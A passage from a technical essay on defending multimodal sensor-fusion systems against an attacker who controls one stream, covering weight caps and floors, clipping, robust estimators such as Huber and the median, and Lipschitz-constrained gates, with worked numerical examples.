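A floor on every weight also implies a cap, and a tight enough cap implies a floor. If each of the other $n-1$ streams keeps at least $f$, the remaining stream can have at most $1-(n-1)f$. A cap of $c$ leaves every stream at least $1-(n-1)c$, whenever that number is positive. With three streams, a floor of 0.1 implies a cap of 0.8, and a cap of 0.4 implies a floor of 0.2. A cap of 0.5 implies no floor, because two streams can have all the weight. With two streams, a cap and a floor are the same rule, so holding the camera to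 at most 0.7 guarantees the lidar at least 0.3.

A cap on every stream also limits the total movement of the weights, which matters for the weight route. The sum of absolute changes equals twice the sum of each stream's larger weight (before or after the attack), minus 2. No weight exceeds $c$, so

$$\sum_j|w_j'-w_j|\;\le\;2(nc-1).$$

With three streams, the absolute changes in the fusion weights can sum to at most 1 under a cap of 0.5 and at most 0.4 under a cap of 0.4, compared with at most 2 for an uncapped softmax.

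### Softer ways to build the same bounds

A designer can also mix the gate's weights with equal ones:

$$\tilde w_i=(1-a)\,w_i+\frac{a}{n}.$$

With $n=3$ and $a=0.3$, mixing raises a weight of 0 to the floor of 0.1 and lowers a weight of 1 to the cap of 0.8. It also multiplies every change in the weights by $1-a$, so the total change in the radar attack falls from 1.51 to 1.06. But mixing alters the weights on every input, even ordinary ones that need no correction.

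Limiting the gate's scores before the softmax has a similar effect. If every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, no stream's weight can be more than $e^{2B}$ times another's, and the weights stay between

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{2B}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2B}}.$$

For three streams and scores in $[-1,1]$, these limits are about 0.06 and 0.79.

All three constructions can produce a cap of 0.5 with three streams, but they treat the clear-day weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 differently.

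| Construction | Floor | Clear-day weights become |
|---|---|---|
| Clip and share the excess by multiplying | 0 | 0.50, 0.37, 0.13 |
| Mix with equal weights, $a=0.75$ | 0.25 | 0.42, 0.31, 0.27 |
| Clip scores to ±0.35 | 0.20 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 |

Clipping the weights changes the gate's output least. Clipping the scores makes the camera and lidar scores equal, because both are above the limit.

Training can also undo a limit on the scores. In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) built a language model whose router produces scores between −1 and 1, so with 32 experts, no expert's weight could exceed about 0.19. They found the gate "too conservative" and divided the scores by a learned temperature. This suited their goal of a better language model, but it removes most of the protection. A temperature of 0.3 would let a three-stream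 gate give one stream a weight of 0.997. The learned factor in Doruk and Ates's weather-based gate could loosen a limit in the same way, so a designer who relies on bounded scores has to bound any such factor too.

A cap can even arise by accident. Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, estimate the noise $\eta_i$ in each stream and weight the stream by how much of the total noise lies in the others. As a share of the total weight, their formula works out as

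$$\frac{1}{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{\eta_i^2}{\sum_k\eta_k^2}\Big).$$

With $n$ streams, no stream's share of the weight can fall below zero or exceed $1/(n-1)$, which is one half with three streams and no limit with two. If the estimated noise is 0.1 in one of three streams and 0.5 in each of the others, the cleanest stream gets 0.49. Weights inversely proportional to $\eta^2$ would give it 0.93. Each noise estimate depends only on its own stream, so an attacker who controls one of the three streams cannot make another look noisy, and can get at most half the weight by making the controlled stream look perfectly clean. Meng and Wei tested the method on noisy and missing inputs but not on attacks.

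### What a cap and a floor protect

In the radar attack, the gate raised the radar's weight to 0.84, and a false radar score of −1 lowered the fused score to −0.42. If the radar's weight is capped at 0.5 and the other two weights are multiplied by the same factor to take up the excess, the weights become 0.37, 0.13 and 0.50. The fused score is then 0.87, and the car brakes.

The cap also gives a guarantee that holds however the gate divides the remaining weight. Let $m$ be the lowest score among the clean streams, and suppose it is positive. The attacker can make the fused score negative only by sending a score below

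$$-\,m\,\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

The lowest clean score in the example is the lidar's 2, so an attack succeeds only if the radar score falls below −0.5 at a cap of 0.8, below −2 at a cap of 0.5, or below −3 at a cap of 0.4. An attacker who can send −100 succeeds at all three caps, so the content needs a bound as well.

An upper bound of 0.5 on the radar's weight doesn't prevent the attacker from reducing the camera's weight to zero, because the gate can still give the radar and lidar 0.5 each. That is harmless if the lidar has detected the obstacle. But if the lidar has missed it, perhaps because a black car reflects little laser light, the camera may be the only stream that could have corrected the mistake. A lower bound on the camera's weight ensures that the camera still contributes to the fused result.

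The designer can't know in advance which stream an attacker will control, so the floor must apply to every stream, including the corrupted one. With a floor of 0.1, the radar keeps a tenth of the weight even if the gate has correctly detected that the radar is under attack. If the camera and lidar share the other 0.9 in their usual ratio, a radar score below −24.6 still flips the decision. Without the floor, the gate could have prevented this by setting the radar's weight to zero.

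With separate sigmoid gates, the floor matters more than the cap. The weights have no fixed total, so a stream capped at 0.5 can still dominate if the attacker drives the other weights towards zero. In the earlier sigmoid example, an attacker did this and lowered the fused score to −0.05. If each gate instead produced weights between 0.2 and 1, the same attack would leave a fused score of 0.76. With $n$ streams, a cap $c$ and a floor $f$, a stream's share of the total weight is at most $c/(c+(n-1)f)$, which is 0.71 for three streams with these bounds. Park and colleagues' camera gate also has a minimum of 0.2.

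Whether attackers gain more by raising the weight on their own stream or by lowering the weight on others depends on the task. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that answers questions about videos by changing only the audio. On one set of questions, attacks designed to increase attention to the audio made 56% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 19% for attacks designed to reduce attention to the pictures. On a second set, the figures were 44% and 49%. These results don't isolate the effect of the weights, since any change to the audio also changes its content. An attack aimed directly at the features extracted from the audio was more successful than either, at 89% on the first set and 57% on the second.

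### Attention needs a cap on the whole stream

Many newer systems fuse their streams with attention and have no separate gate. A transformer divides each stream into *tokens*, such as patches of an image or short stretches of sound. To update each token, it uses a softmax to compute attention weights, which set how much the update takes from every available token. The fusion weight of a stream is then the sum of its tokens' attention weights.

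Bounding each token's attention is therefore a poor way to bound a stream's total. If no token may receive more than 0.01 of the attention, a stream of 20 word tokens can receive at most 0.2, but an image of 500 tokens can receive all of it. An attacker who can add tokens, for example by sending a longer recording, can also raise that stream's limit.

In real models, the attention each token receives can differ greatly from the total its input receives. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layers of the video model VideoLLaMA3-7B, an average text token received about 157 times as much attention as an average video token. Yet the video tokens together received 50.9% of the attention because there were so many of them. In the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a text token received 33 times as much attention as an image token, but the image as a whole received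 54.4%. When Wu and colleagues repeated the audio tokens of another model ten times without adding information, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per audio token rose from 1.16 to 8.70. A cap on each token's weight would be less likely to take effect as a stream grew in this way.

Limiting the attention on any single token addresses one kind of attack, in which an image patch is designed to draw most of a transformer's attention to one token (*Give Me Your Attention*, 2022). To limit a whole stream, the designer has to add up the attention its tokens receive and, if the total exceeds the cap, scale their weights down by the same factor. If the image tokens receive 0.8 of the attention and the text tokens 0.2, a cap of 0.5 multiplies every image weight by 0.625 and every text weight by 2.5, so that the weights still sum to 1.

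Even this limits only one layer. After the first layer, the text tokens already contain information from the image, and later layers that attend to them pass it on. Suppose that in each of two layers a token takes half its content from the image and half from the text tokens. After the first layer, the text tokens are half image, so after the second, three-quarters of the content can come from the image. Real transformers also carry each token's old content forward, which changes these figures. A cap is easiest to interpret in a system that fuses its input streams only once.

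### Penalties that only encourage spread weights

Instead of enforcing a bound, many designers train the gate to spread its weights. The usual measure of spread is the entropy,

$$H(w)=-\sum_i w_i\log w_i,$$

which is zero when one stream has all the weight and $\log n$ when all the weights are equal. During training, the loss includes an extra term $-\lambda H(w)$, which makes concentrated weights costly. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price.

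Chlon, Chlon and Awada (2025), in *AECF*, combine such a penalty with a masking schedule that hides each stream at random during training, rarely at first and eventually 40% of the time. A third component discourages the system from becoming more confident when it loses a stream. In the main test, the system had to name what captioned photographs showed. The table gives mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the test hid none, 30% or 50% of the inputs.

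| Version | None hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.628 | 0.535 | 0.440 |
| Without entropy penalty | 0.611 | 0.531 | 0.443 |
| Without masking schedule | 0.607 | 0.444 | 0.340 |
| Equal weights, no gate | 0.598 | 0.346 | 0.228 |

Removing the penalty barely changes the scores with missing inputs, and at 50% the system does very slightly better without it. The penalty helps most clearly on complete inputs, where it raises the score by 0.017. Removing the masking schedule lowers the scores with missing inputs by about 0.09 and 0.10, roughly half of the full system's advantage over equal weights. The other half remains, so the learned gate seems to help even without the schedule.

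Without masking, the average entropy of the gate also fell to 0.12, although the penalty was still active. For a single input with two streams, that corresponds to weights of about 0.97 and 0.03. The penalty's small coefficient helps explain why it didn't prevent this. Even at the coefficient's largest value, 0.08, moving from equal weights to an entropy of 0.12 adds only 0.046 to the loss, which a small gain on the task can offset.

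Chlon and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the extra loss from missing streams by $\log n/\lambda_{\min}$ plus terms that shrink during training, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest value the coefficient can take. Even at 0.08, this bound is 8.7, but the extra loss can never exceed 1 because the theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1. The text describes a coefficient that depends on each input and rises when the streams' predictions are uncertain, but the training algorithm raises a single coefficient from zero on a fixed schedule, epoch by epoch. If the experiments followed the algorithm, they did not test the adaptive penalty.

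More fundamentally, a penalty of this kind acts only during training. Once the system is in use, an input unlike the training data can still produce weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The experiments tested missing streams, not inputs deliberately chosen to produce such weights.

A gate whose average weights are well spread can still rely mostly on one stream for a particular input. In *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026), which combines text, audio and video, no stream's average weight exceeded 0.53 in any configuration. Yet for one plainly worded greeting, the gate gave about 90% of the weight to the audio. This was right because the speaker's warm tone carried the meaning, and a cap of 0.5 would have prevented it. But without a cap, an attacker who controls the audio could also push its weight that high.

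### Evidence from attacks

No published experiment appears to test a hard cap or floor on fusion weights against an attacker who controls one sensor, so the case for these bounds rests on the arithmetic above and on results from related problems.

*Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combined a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise scenes. Combining them helped against attacks only when the two networks were sufficiently different and both contributed substantially. On a dataset where the scene network had little influence on the joint decision, the combination gave no protection. This favours balanced weights, but the system had no gate for an attacker to mislead.

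A closer test comes from federated learning, in which many clients, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. Each client sends proposed model changes to a central server, which combines them in a weighted sum. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) let the server learn the weights, with a cap on each and a limit on how many clients can have nonzero weight. They simulated 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. When 40% of clients trained on false labels, accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 62.2% for the best rival defense. Against colluding clients whose changes were small enough to pass for ordinary variation, accuracy was 41.6%, slightly worse than the 44.7% for plain averaging.

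Parsa and colleagues also clip the size of each client's changes, so the results cannot show how much the cap contributed. Capping each client's weight doesn't cap the combined weight of a group, just as capping each token's weight doesn't cap the total for a stream. If the cap were 1/120, 80 malicious clients could together hold two-thirds of the weight. Where the defense worked well, it mainly drove the malicious clients' weights to zero, which a floor would have prevented.

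## Why must a stream's content be bounded as well as its weight?

A stream with a capped weight can still flip the decision if its content is extreme enough. Suppose three streams each have a fixed weight of 1/3, and each favours the correct class over its closest rival by a margin of 4. If an attacker changes the third stream's margin to −20, the average margin drops from 4 to −4 and the decision flips.

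Now suppose the system clips every margin to the range from −5 to 5 before averaging. The false margin counts as −5, the average is +1, and the decision holds. A false margin of −2,000 would also count as −5 and give the same result.

Equal weights can work well when nobody is attacking. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) compares several ways to combine camera and lidar features under ordinary sensor corruptions, and plain averaging does best overall. But when Yang and colleagues attacked any one of three equally weighted streams, action accuracy fell from 27.6% to 0.0%. Their system averaged raw class scores, which have no upper limit.

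### A joint rule for weight and content

Let $w$ be the attacked stream's weight after the attack, $m$ the smallest margin among the clean streams, and $B$ the clipping limit. The clean streams contribute at least $(1-w)m$ to the fused margin, and the attacked stream subtracts at most $wB$. The decision therefore survives if $(1-w)m>wB$, or

$$w<\frac{m}{m+B}.$$

With $m=4$ and $B=5$, the attacked stream's weight must be below 0.44. A three-stream system with a cap of 0.4 meets this condition and keeps the fused margin at or above 0.4, but in a two-stream system with a cap of 0.5, the margin can fall to $0.5\times4-0.5\times5=-0.5$.

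Tighter clipping cannot make the two-stream system satisfy the rule. It also clips the clean margins, so $m$ never exceeds $B$ and the right-hand side never exceeds 1/2. One of the two streams always has at least half the weight, so the rule fails when that stream is attacked. With three streams, the cap must be at least 1/3, so the rule holds only if $m$ exceeds $B/2$. At $B=5$, even the weaker clean stream needs a margin above 2.5.

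Clipping also removes useful information. Suppose one sensor sees an obstacle clearly and the other two slightly favour the wrong answer, with margins of 6, −1 and −1. The plain average is 1.33, which gives the correct answer. Clipping at 5 lowers the average to 1. Clipping at 1 makes all three margins the same size, so the majority decides the result and the average falls to −0.33, which gives the wrong answer.

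### Influence and breakdown

Statisticians met the same problem when they averaged measurements that contained gross errors, and they developed two ways to describe it. The influence function is essentially a derivative, as *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) explains. Mix a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of data at the point $x$ into the distribution $F$, and divide the change in the estimate $T$ by $\varepsilon$:

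$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\delta_x$ stands for data that all lie at $x$. For the mean, the influence is $x$ minus the mean, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from it. An estimator has *bounded influence* if its influence function stays within a finite range.

One stream out of three is hardly a tiny fraction, so the second measure suits sensor fusion better. The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give it as $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ values and about 1/2 for the median. They also prove a limit for every estimator that moves by the same amount as the data when all the data shift together. Its breakdown point cannot exceed

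$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With three streams, this gives 2/3, so a good estimator can withstand one false stream but not two. With two streams, it gives 1/2, so one false stream is enough.

A system that clips margins to a fixed range can have a breakdown point of 1 and still make the wrong decision. Davies and Gather note that prior knowledge of the possible range can raise the breakdown point to 1, and no attack can push an average of margins clipped to [−5, 5] below −5. But the breakdown point measures how much corruption it takes to make the fused margin infinite, and a classifier fails as soon as that margin becomes negative. A clipped system therefore still needs the joint rule.

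### Capping influence or removing it

Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, introduced estimators that lie between the mean and the median. Each value pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its distance, up to a limit $k$. The estimate is the point where the pulls balance:

$$\sum_i\psi(x_i-T)=0,\qquad \psi(r)=\max(-k,\min(k,r)).$$

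With margins of 4, 4 and −20 and $k=2$, the false margin pulls the estimate $T$ down with a force of 2, and each clean margin pulls it up with a force of $4-T$. These forces balance at $T=3$, and replacing −20 with −200 doesn't change the result. As $k$ approaches zero, $T$ approaches the median, 4, while any $k$ of at least 16 gives the mean, −4.

In a *redescending* estimator, the pull eventually shrinks back to zero as the distance grows. The Soft Medoid, from *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020), behaves similarly. It adds up each value's distances to all the others, divides the total by a constant called the temperature, and passes the negative of the result through a softmax to get the value's weight, so remote values get very little weight. The table shows the fused margin when two clean margins are 4 and the third varies.

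| Method | Third margin 1 | −7.5 | −20 | −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 0.17 | −4.00 | −64.00 |
| Mean after clipping to ±5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Huber, $k=2$ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Median | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Soft Medoid, temperature 10 | 3.19 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 4.00 |

Huber's estimator is like capping a stream, because a false value keeps a fixed amount of influence however extreme it becomes. The Soft Medoid is closer to rejecting the stream. It recovers completely from the most extreme value, but an attacker who knows the method would choose a moderate one, and in this example a value of about −7.5 does the most damage.

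Rejection doesn't raise the breakdown point either. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, found a breakdown point of 1/2 for estimators whose influence levels off. For redescending estimators with a bounded penalty, it is typically slightly lower.

Research on adversarial patches combines the two approaches. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that scores hundreds of small, overlapping regions of an image separately and then combines the scores. Each region resembles a stream with a small fixed weight, and a patch can reach only a limited number of regions. The table gives results for photographs in ten classes and patches covering 2% of the image. Provable accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly regardless of the patch's appearance or position.

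| Treatment of region scores | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No upper bound | 95.5% | 0% |
| Squeezed into the range −1 to 1 | 94.9% | 60.9% |
| Suspicious regions removed | 95.0% | 86.7% |

The first row shows the effect of limiting weight alone. The second row comes from an earlier defense, Clipped BagNet, which certifies an image when the clean regions' total lead exceeds twice the number of corrupted regions. This is the joint rule with $B=2$, because each corrupted region can favour the wrong class by at most 2. Xiang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of removal to their different training method, so rejection doesn't account for the whole 26-point gap.

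Removing regions from an image also does less harm than removing a sensor from a car. The network in the third row has 676 regions, and hiding a block of 36 lowered its accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.8% before any defense. A system that rejects one of three sensors loses a third of its inputs. Clipping can also reduce accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues clipped each region's scores to between 0 and 5, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.0% in a standard network but from 92.5% to 73.8% in one with very small regions. Few of those small regions support the correct class, and those few need high scores to outweigh the rest, as in the example with margins of 6, −1 and −1.

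Even when each input's influence is limited, many inputs can add up to a large error. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied networks that update each point in a graph by combining the features of its neighbours. They tested existing defenses with adaptive attacks that added or removed connections. The three best defenses all used estimators in which an outlier's influence levels off, and all eventually did worse than a network that ignored the graph. Hou, Feng and colleagues attribute this to the small, fixed bias that each false neighbour adds. Their redescending estimator stayed close to the true mean in a simulation with a growing share of outliers. One attacked sensor out of three adds only one such bias, but a sensor that supplies hundreds of tokens to a transformer could add hundreds.

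### Median and trimmed-mean fusion

When one of three margins is false, the median lies between the two clean ones. A false margin outside that range cannot be the median, and one inside it does little harm. No false margin can flip the decision if both clean streams favour the correct class, but when they disagree, with margins of 4 and −1 for example, the attacker can decide the result by sending any negative number.

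The median also makes little use of confidence. For clean margins of 6, −1 and −1, the median is −1, which gives the wrong answer, although the mean is correct. A trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end and averages the rest, so it uses more of the data than the median does. With margins of 3, 4, 4, 5 and −20, dropping one value from each end gives 3.67, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary mean. With only three streams, dropping one value from each end leaves only the median.

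Taking a separate median for each class score can let one attacked stream make the wrong class win. Suppose one clean stream scores the correct class 10 and its rival 9, and another scores them 2 and 1. The attacked stream scores them −100 and 100. The median score is 2 for the correct class and 9 for the rival, so the rival wins even though both clean streams score the correct class higher. Fusion must therefore take the median of each margin, the difference between two classes' scores within a stream.

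Fusing whole feature vectors also requires a common space, because the distance between a camera feature and a lidar feature is meaningless if their encoders use unrelated coordinates. Once the vectors are comparable, multivariate estimators can combine them. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), which studies distributed training with malicious participants, proves a robustness guarantee for a multivariate Huber estimator, and the guarantee's constants match the state of the art.

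These methods still need a bound on the gate. A weighted median sorts the streams by margin and picks the one at which the accumulated weight passes one half. In the radar attack, the gate gave the radar a weight of 0.84, so the weighted median of the three scores is the radar's false score, −1. With a cap of 0.4 on every stream, the camera, lidar and radar have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the weighted median is the lidar's score of 2, even if the radar reports −100. Geisler and colleagues similarly prove that no attack can move the weighted Soft Medoid arbitrarily far as long as the attacked inputs have less total weight than the clean ones.

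### When two streams disagree

With two streams, the median equals the mean, and trimming one value from each end leaves nothing. Choosing a different estimator would not solve this. Suppose the camera gives a margin of 4 for "obstacle" and the lidar gives −4. There may be an obstacle and a corrupted lidar, or a clear road and a corrupted camera. The data are identical in both cases, so any rule that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

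*Among Us* (2023) applies sample consensus, a method for finding a set of inputs that agree, to robots that share their perception features. With three inputs, if two agree, the third can be identified as the outlier, but when there are only two and they disagree, neither has another input to support it. Yang and colleagues likewise limit their study to three or more streams.

When its sensors disagree, a two-sensor system needs other information to decide which one is right. It might use earlier frames, a physical limit on how fast an object can move, or the knowledge that one sensor is much harder to attack. A car can also brake whenever its sensors disagree. This protects against an attack that hides an obstacle from one sensor, but it lets an attacker stop the car by making one sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there.

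### Bounding features inside a network

Systems that fuse features before making a prediction have no margins to clip at that stage. They can limit the length of each stream's feature vector instead:

$$v\leftarrow v\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{B_v}{\|v\|}\right).$$

*Norm clipping* shortens any vector longer than $B_v$ to length $B_v$ without changing its direction, and leaves other vectors unchanged. If one linear layer follows the fusion, with rows $W_y$ and $W_j$ for the correct class and a competing class, no stream can contribute more than $B=B_v\|W_y-W_j\|$ to the margin between them. Deeper layers need their own bound because they could magnify a small difference.

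In late fusion, the simplest way to bound each stream's content is to average probabilities instead of raw scores. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $B=1$. If each clean stream gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and the rival class 0.05, the margin is 0.85 and the attacked stream's weight must stay below 0.46. If the clean probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the limit falls to 0.17, and three equally weighted streams exceed it because each has a weight of 1/3.

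Normalisation goes further than clipping and divides every feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1. An attacker can no longer gain influence by making a vector longer but can still choose its direction. Suppose the two clean vectors are each at 60° to the direction that best supports the correct class. Measured along a unit vector in that direction, each contributes a margin of cos 60°, or 0.5. The attacker can point the third vector the opposite way and contribute −1, so with equal weights the fused margin is zero. If both clean vectors are at more than 60°, the fused margin is negative and the classification is wrong.

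Normalisation also enlarges weak signals. If a camera in the dark produces a feature vector of length 0.01, normalisation makes it 100 times longer, so its noise counts as much as a clear view. An input change that moves the original vector by only 0.02 can then reverse the normalised vector. Norm clipping would leave the vector short, so it would have little effect on the fused output.

Some designs normalise the vectors that determine attention weights. *QUEST* (2026) reports that its spherical form of attention was more accurate than standard attention under every attack tested on image transformers. Normalisation mainly limits how feature length affects the weights, and doesn't by itself bound the content that those weights multiply.

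### Robust estimators inside attention

The weighted average that an attention layer computes is the point $z$ that minimises $\sum_j a_j\|v_j-z\|^2$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ the content of token $j$. Because the distances are squared, tokens whose content is far from $z$ have a large influence on it. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. The layer computes an estimate, measures each token's distance from it, gives distant tokens less weight, and averages again. Three rounds are usually enough, and the layer works in a trained network without further training.

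Their redescending version multiplies each attention weight by

$$\max\!\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j-z\|}-\frac{1}{\gamma},\,0\right),$$

which removes any token farther than $\gamma$ from the current estimate. They compared it with a Huber version on BERT, a language model, which had to identify the topic of news articles. An attack that replaces words with similar ones reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 19.7%. The Huber version raised accuracy under attack to 24.2%, and the redescending version raised it to 39.2% while lowering clean accuracy by one point. Adversarial training alone reached 42.1%, and adding the redescending layer brought this to 56.8%. Rejection wasn't always better, though: on LLaMA, a larger language model, the Huber version and a Huber-redescending hybrid were more robust than the others.

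On an image transformer, the robust layer raised accuracy from 1.83% to 48.11% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.74% to 98.40%. The attack follows gradients, and repeated reweighting can make gradients less informative without making the network safer. Some of the gain may therefore come from a weaker attack. The BERT result is easier to trust because the word-replacement attack doesn't use gradients.

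A redescending layer also needs a good starting estimate. For the earlier margins of 4, 4 and −20, with $\gamma=10$, the ordinary average gives a first estimate of −4. The clean values are 8 away and the false one is 16 away, so the layer removes the false value and the next estimate is 4. But if the attacker sends −80, the first estimate is −24. All three values are then more than 10 away, so the layer removes them all. Starting from the median would avoid this.

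These experiments attacked models with a single kind of input, where the false tokens share attention with many clean ones. In a fusion system, every token from the attacked sensor may be false. In the VideoLLaMA3-7B example, the video tokens received just over half the attention. If an attacker controlled the video, a robust estimator could treat the clean text as the outlier. The system would need to cap the video stream's total weight below one half before applying the estimator.

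## What does a Lipschitz-constrained gate guarantee?

A cap limits how much weight a stream can ever have, but an attacker may still be able to move the weights a long way below the cap with a tiny change to the input. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the weights can move. The gate $w(x)$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|w(x')-w(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

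holds for every pair of inputs. Lengths are Euclidean here unless stated otherwise.

In the balanced late-fusion example, the sensitive stream had a certified radius of 1.25 with fixed weights and about 0.25 with an unconstrained gate. If the gate can raise that stream's weight by at most 1 per unit of input change, the lead after an attack is at least $1-4(0.2+\|\delta\|)\|\delta\|$, which gives a radius of 0.41. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per unit increases the radius to 0.87.

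### Multiplying the layers

A gate is usually a short chain of layers that ends in a softmax. If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold. The Lipschitz constant of a chain is therefore at most the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the *spectral norm* of its matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector and equals its largest singular value. For an activation function that acts on each number separately, the constant is the function's steepest slope. This is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for both tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

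The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the second does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard, so designers have to accept some upper bound.

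The guarantee can be slightly tighter when an attacker controls only one stream. If the gate's first layer takes the concatenated streams as input, its weight matrix has a separate block of columns for each stream, and only the attacked stream's block multiplies the attacker's change. The spectral norm of that block is never more than that of the whole matrix. A designer can also set a lower limit on an exposed sensor's block than on the others.

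### The softmax constant

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the softmax has a constant of exactly 1/2, and that this holds for every $p$-norm with $p\ge1$. The proof starts from the derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores:

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial s_i}=w_i(1-w_i),\qquad \frac{\partial w_i}{\partial s_j}=-w_iw_j\quad(j\ne i).$$

These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix $J$. The absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in row $i$ add up to $w_i(1-w_i)$, because the other weights add up to $1-w_i$. The diagonal entry is also $w_i(1-w_i)$, so the absolute values in the whole row add up to $2w_i(1-w_i)$, which is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 when $w_i=1/2$. The matrix is symmetric, so the same limit holds for its columns.

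The largest column sum is the matrix's greatest possible stretch in the 1-norm, which measures a vector by the sum of its absolute entries. The largest row sum plays the same role in the ∞-norm, which uses the largest entry. An interpolation inequality covers the norms in between:

$$\|J\|_p\le\|J\|_1^{1/p}\,\|J\|_\infty^{1-1/p}\le\tfrac12.$$

This constant is the smallest possible. With two streams at equal weight, the softmax responds to a tiny change in the scores at exactly this rate. With more streams, the rate gets arbitrarily close to the constant when two of them split nearly all the weight evenly.

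Many earlier proofs used a constant of 1, which is valid but makes the bound twice as large as necessary. Nair also cites one that used 1/4, which would give a false guarantee. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) still uses 1. Its proof also multiplies the Euclidean change in $K$ weights by $\sqrt K$ to bound the sum of their absolute changes. The earlier bound on the weight route uses that sum. For three streams and a gate constant of 2, an input change of 0.1 gives a sum of at most 0.35. If the clean contents all lie within 1 of a common point, the weight route can move the fused decision by at most 0.35.

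Multiplying the scores by $\lambda$, the inverse of the temperature, makes the softmax's Lipschitz constant $\lambda/2$, which is 1.67 at the temperature of 0.3 considered earlier. A learned temperature can therefore undo a Lipschitz constraint, just as it can undo a limit on the scores. Separate sigmoid gates have a constant of $\lambda/4$, but their weights don't sum to a fixed total, so the same change in the weights can do more harm.

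The softmax is often less sensitive than its Lipschitz constant suggests. At the clear-day weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, its local constant is 0.37, and it approaches zero as one stream takes all the weight. Puigcerver and colleagues note that very large inputs usually push a router into this state. A gate that gives 0.99 of the weight to an attacked stream barely responds to small changes, but this low sensitivity does not protect the fused output because the attacked stream already dominates it.

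### When the bound is too large to help

Suppose the gate's linear layers have spectral norms that multiply to 4, with ReLU activations between them. The softmax halves this bound, so the gate's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. If an attack shifts the gate's input features by 0.1, the weight vector moves by at most 0.2.

But an attacker changes the raw input. If the encoder that produces the features has a constant of 50, the bound for the whole path is 100, and a shift of 0.1 in the raw input could change the weights by up to 10. A limit of 10 is useless, because two sets of nonnegative weights that each sum to one are never more than $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) apart. The bound restricts the weights only when the input changes by less than about 0.0141.

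Large networks have much higher bounds. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, trained image classifiers for both accuracy and a low certified bound. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their first method reduced the bound from 140.6 to 9.8, with 97.1% accuracy compared with 96.5% for ordinary training. It treats all the layers jointly, which avoids much of the looseness that comes from multiplying separate layer bounds, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons. A second method, which needs less computation and limits each layer separately, reached a bound of 13.6 on CIFAR-10 with 83.1% accuracy.

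On ImageNet, the second method gave an 18-layer network a Lipschitz bound of about 65,000 with 63% accuracy. Under that bound, an input change of length 0.001 could move the output by as much as 65. The robustness test used random noise on MNIST, so it doesn't show how well any of these networks would withstand an attack.

A fusion system that passes features from a large encoder to a constrained gate has the same problem. The designer has to constrain the encoder too, or give the gate its own small encoder, which leaves it with simpler features for weighting the sensors.

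### Ways to enforce the limit

*Spectral normalisation* divides each matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch a vector. The guarantee holds for every input, however the network was trained. (Software usually estimates that singular value by repeated multiplication, which approaches it from below, so a strict guarantee needs an accurate final calculation.)

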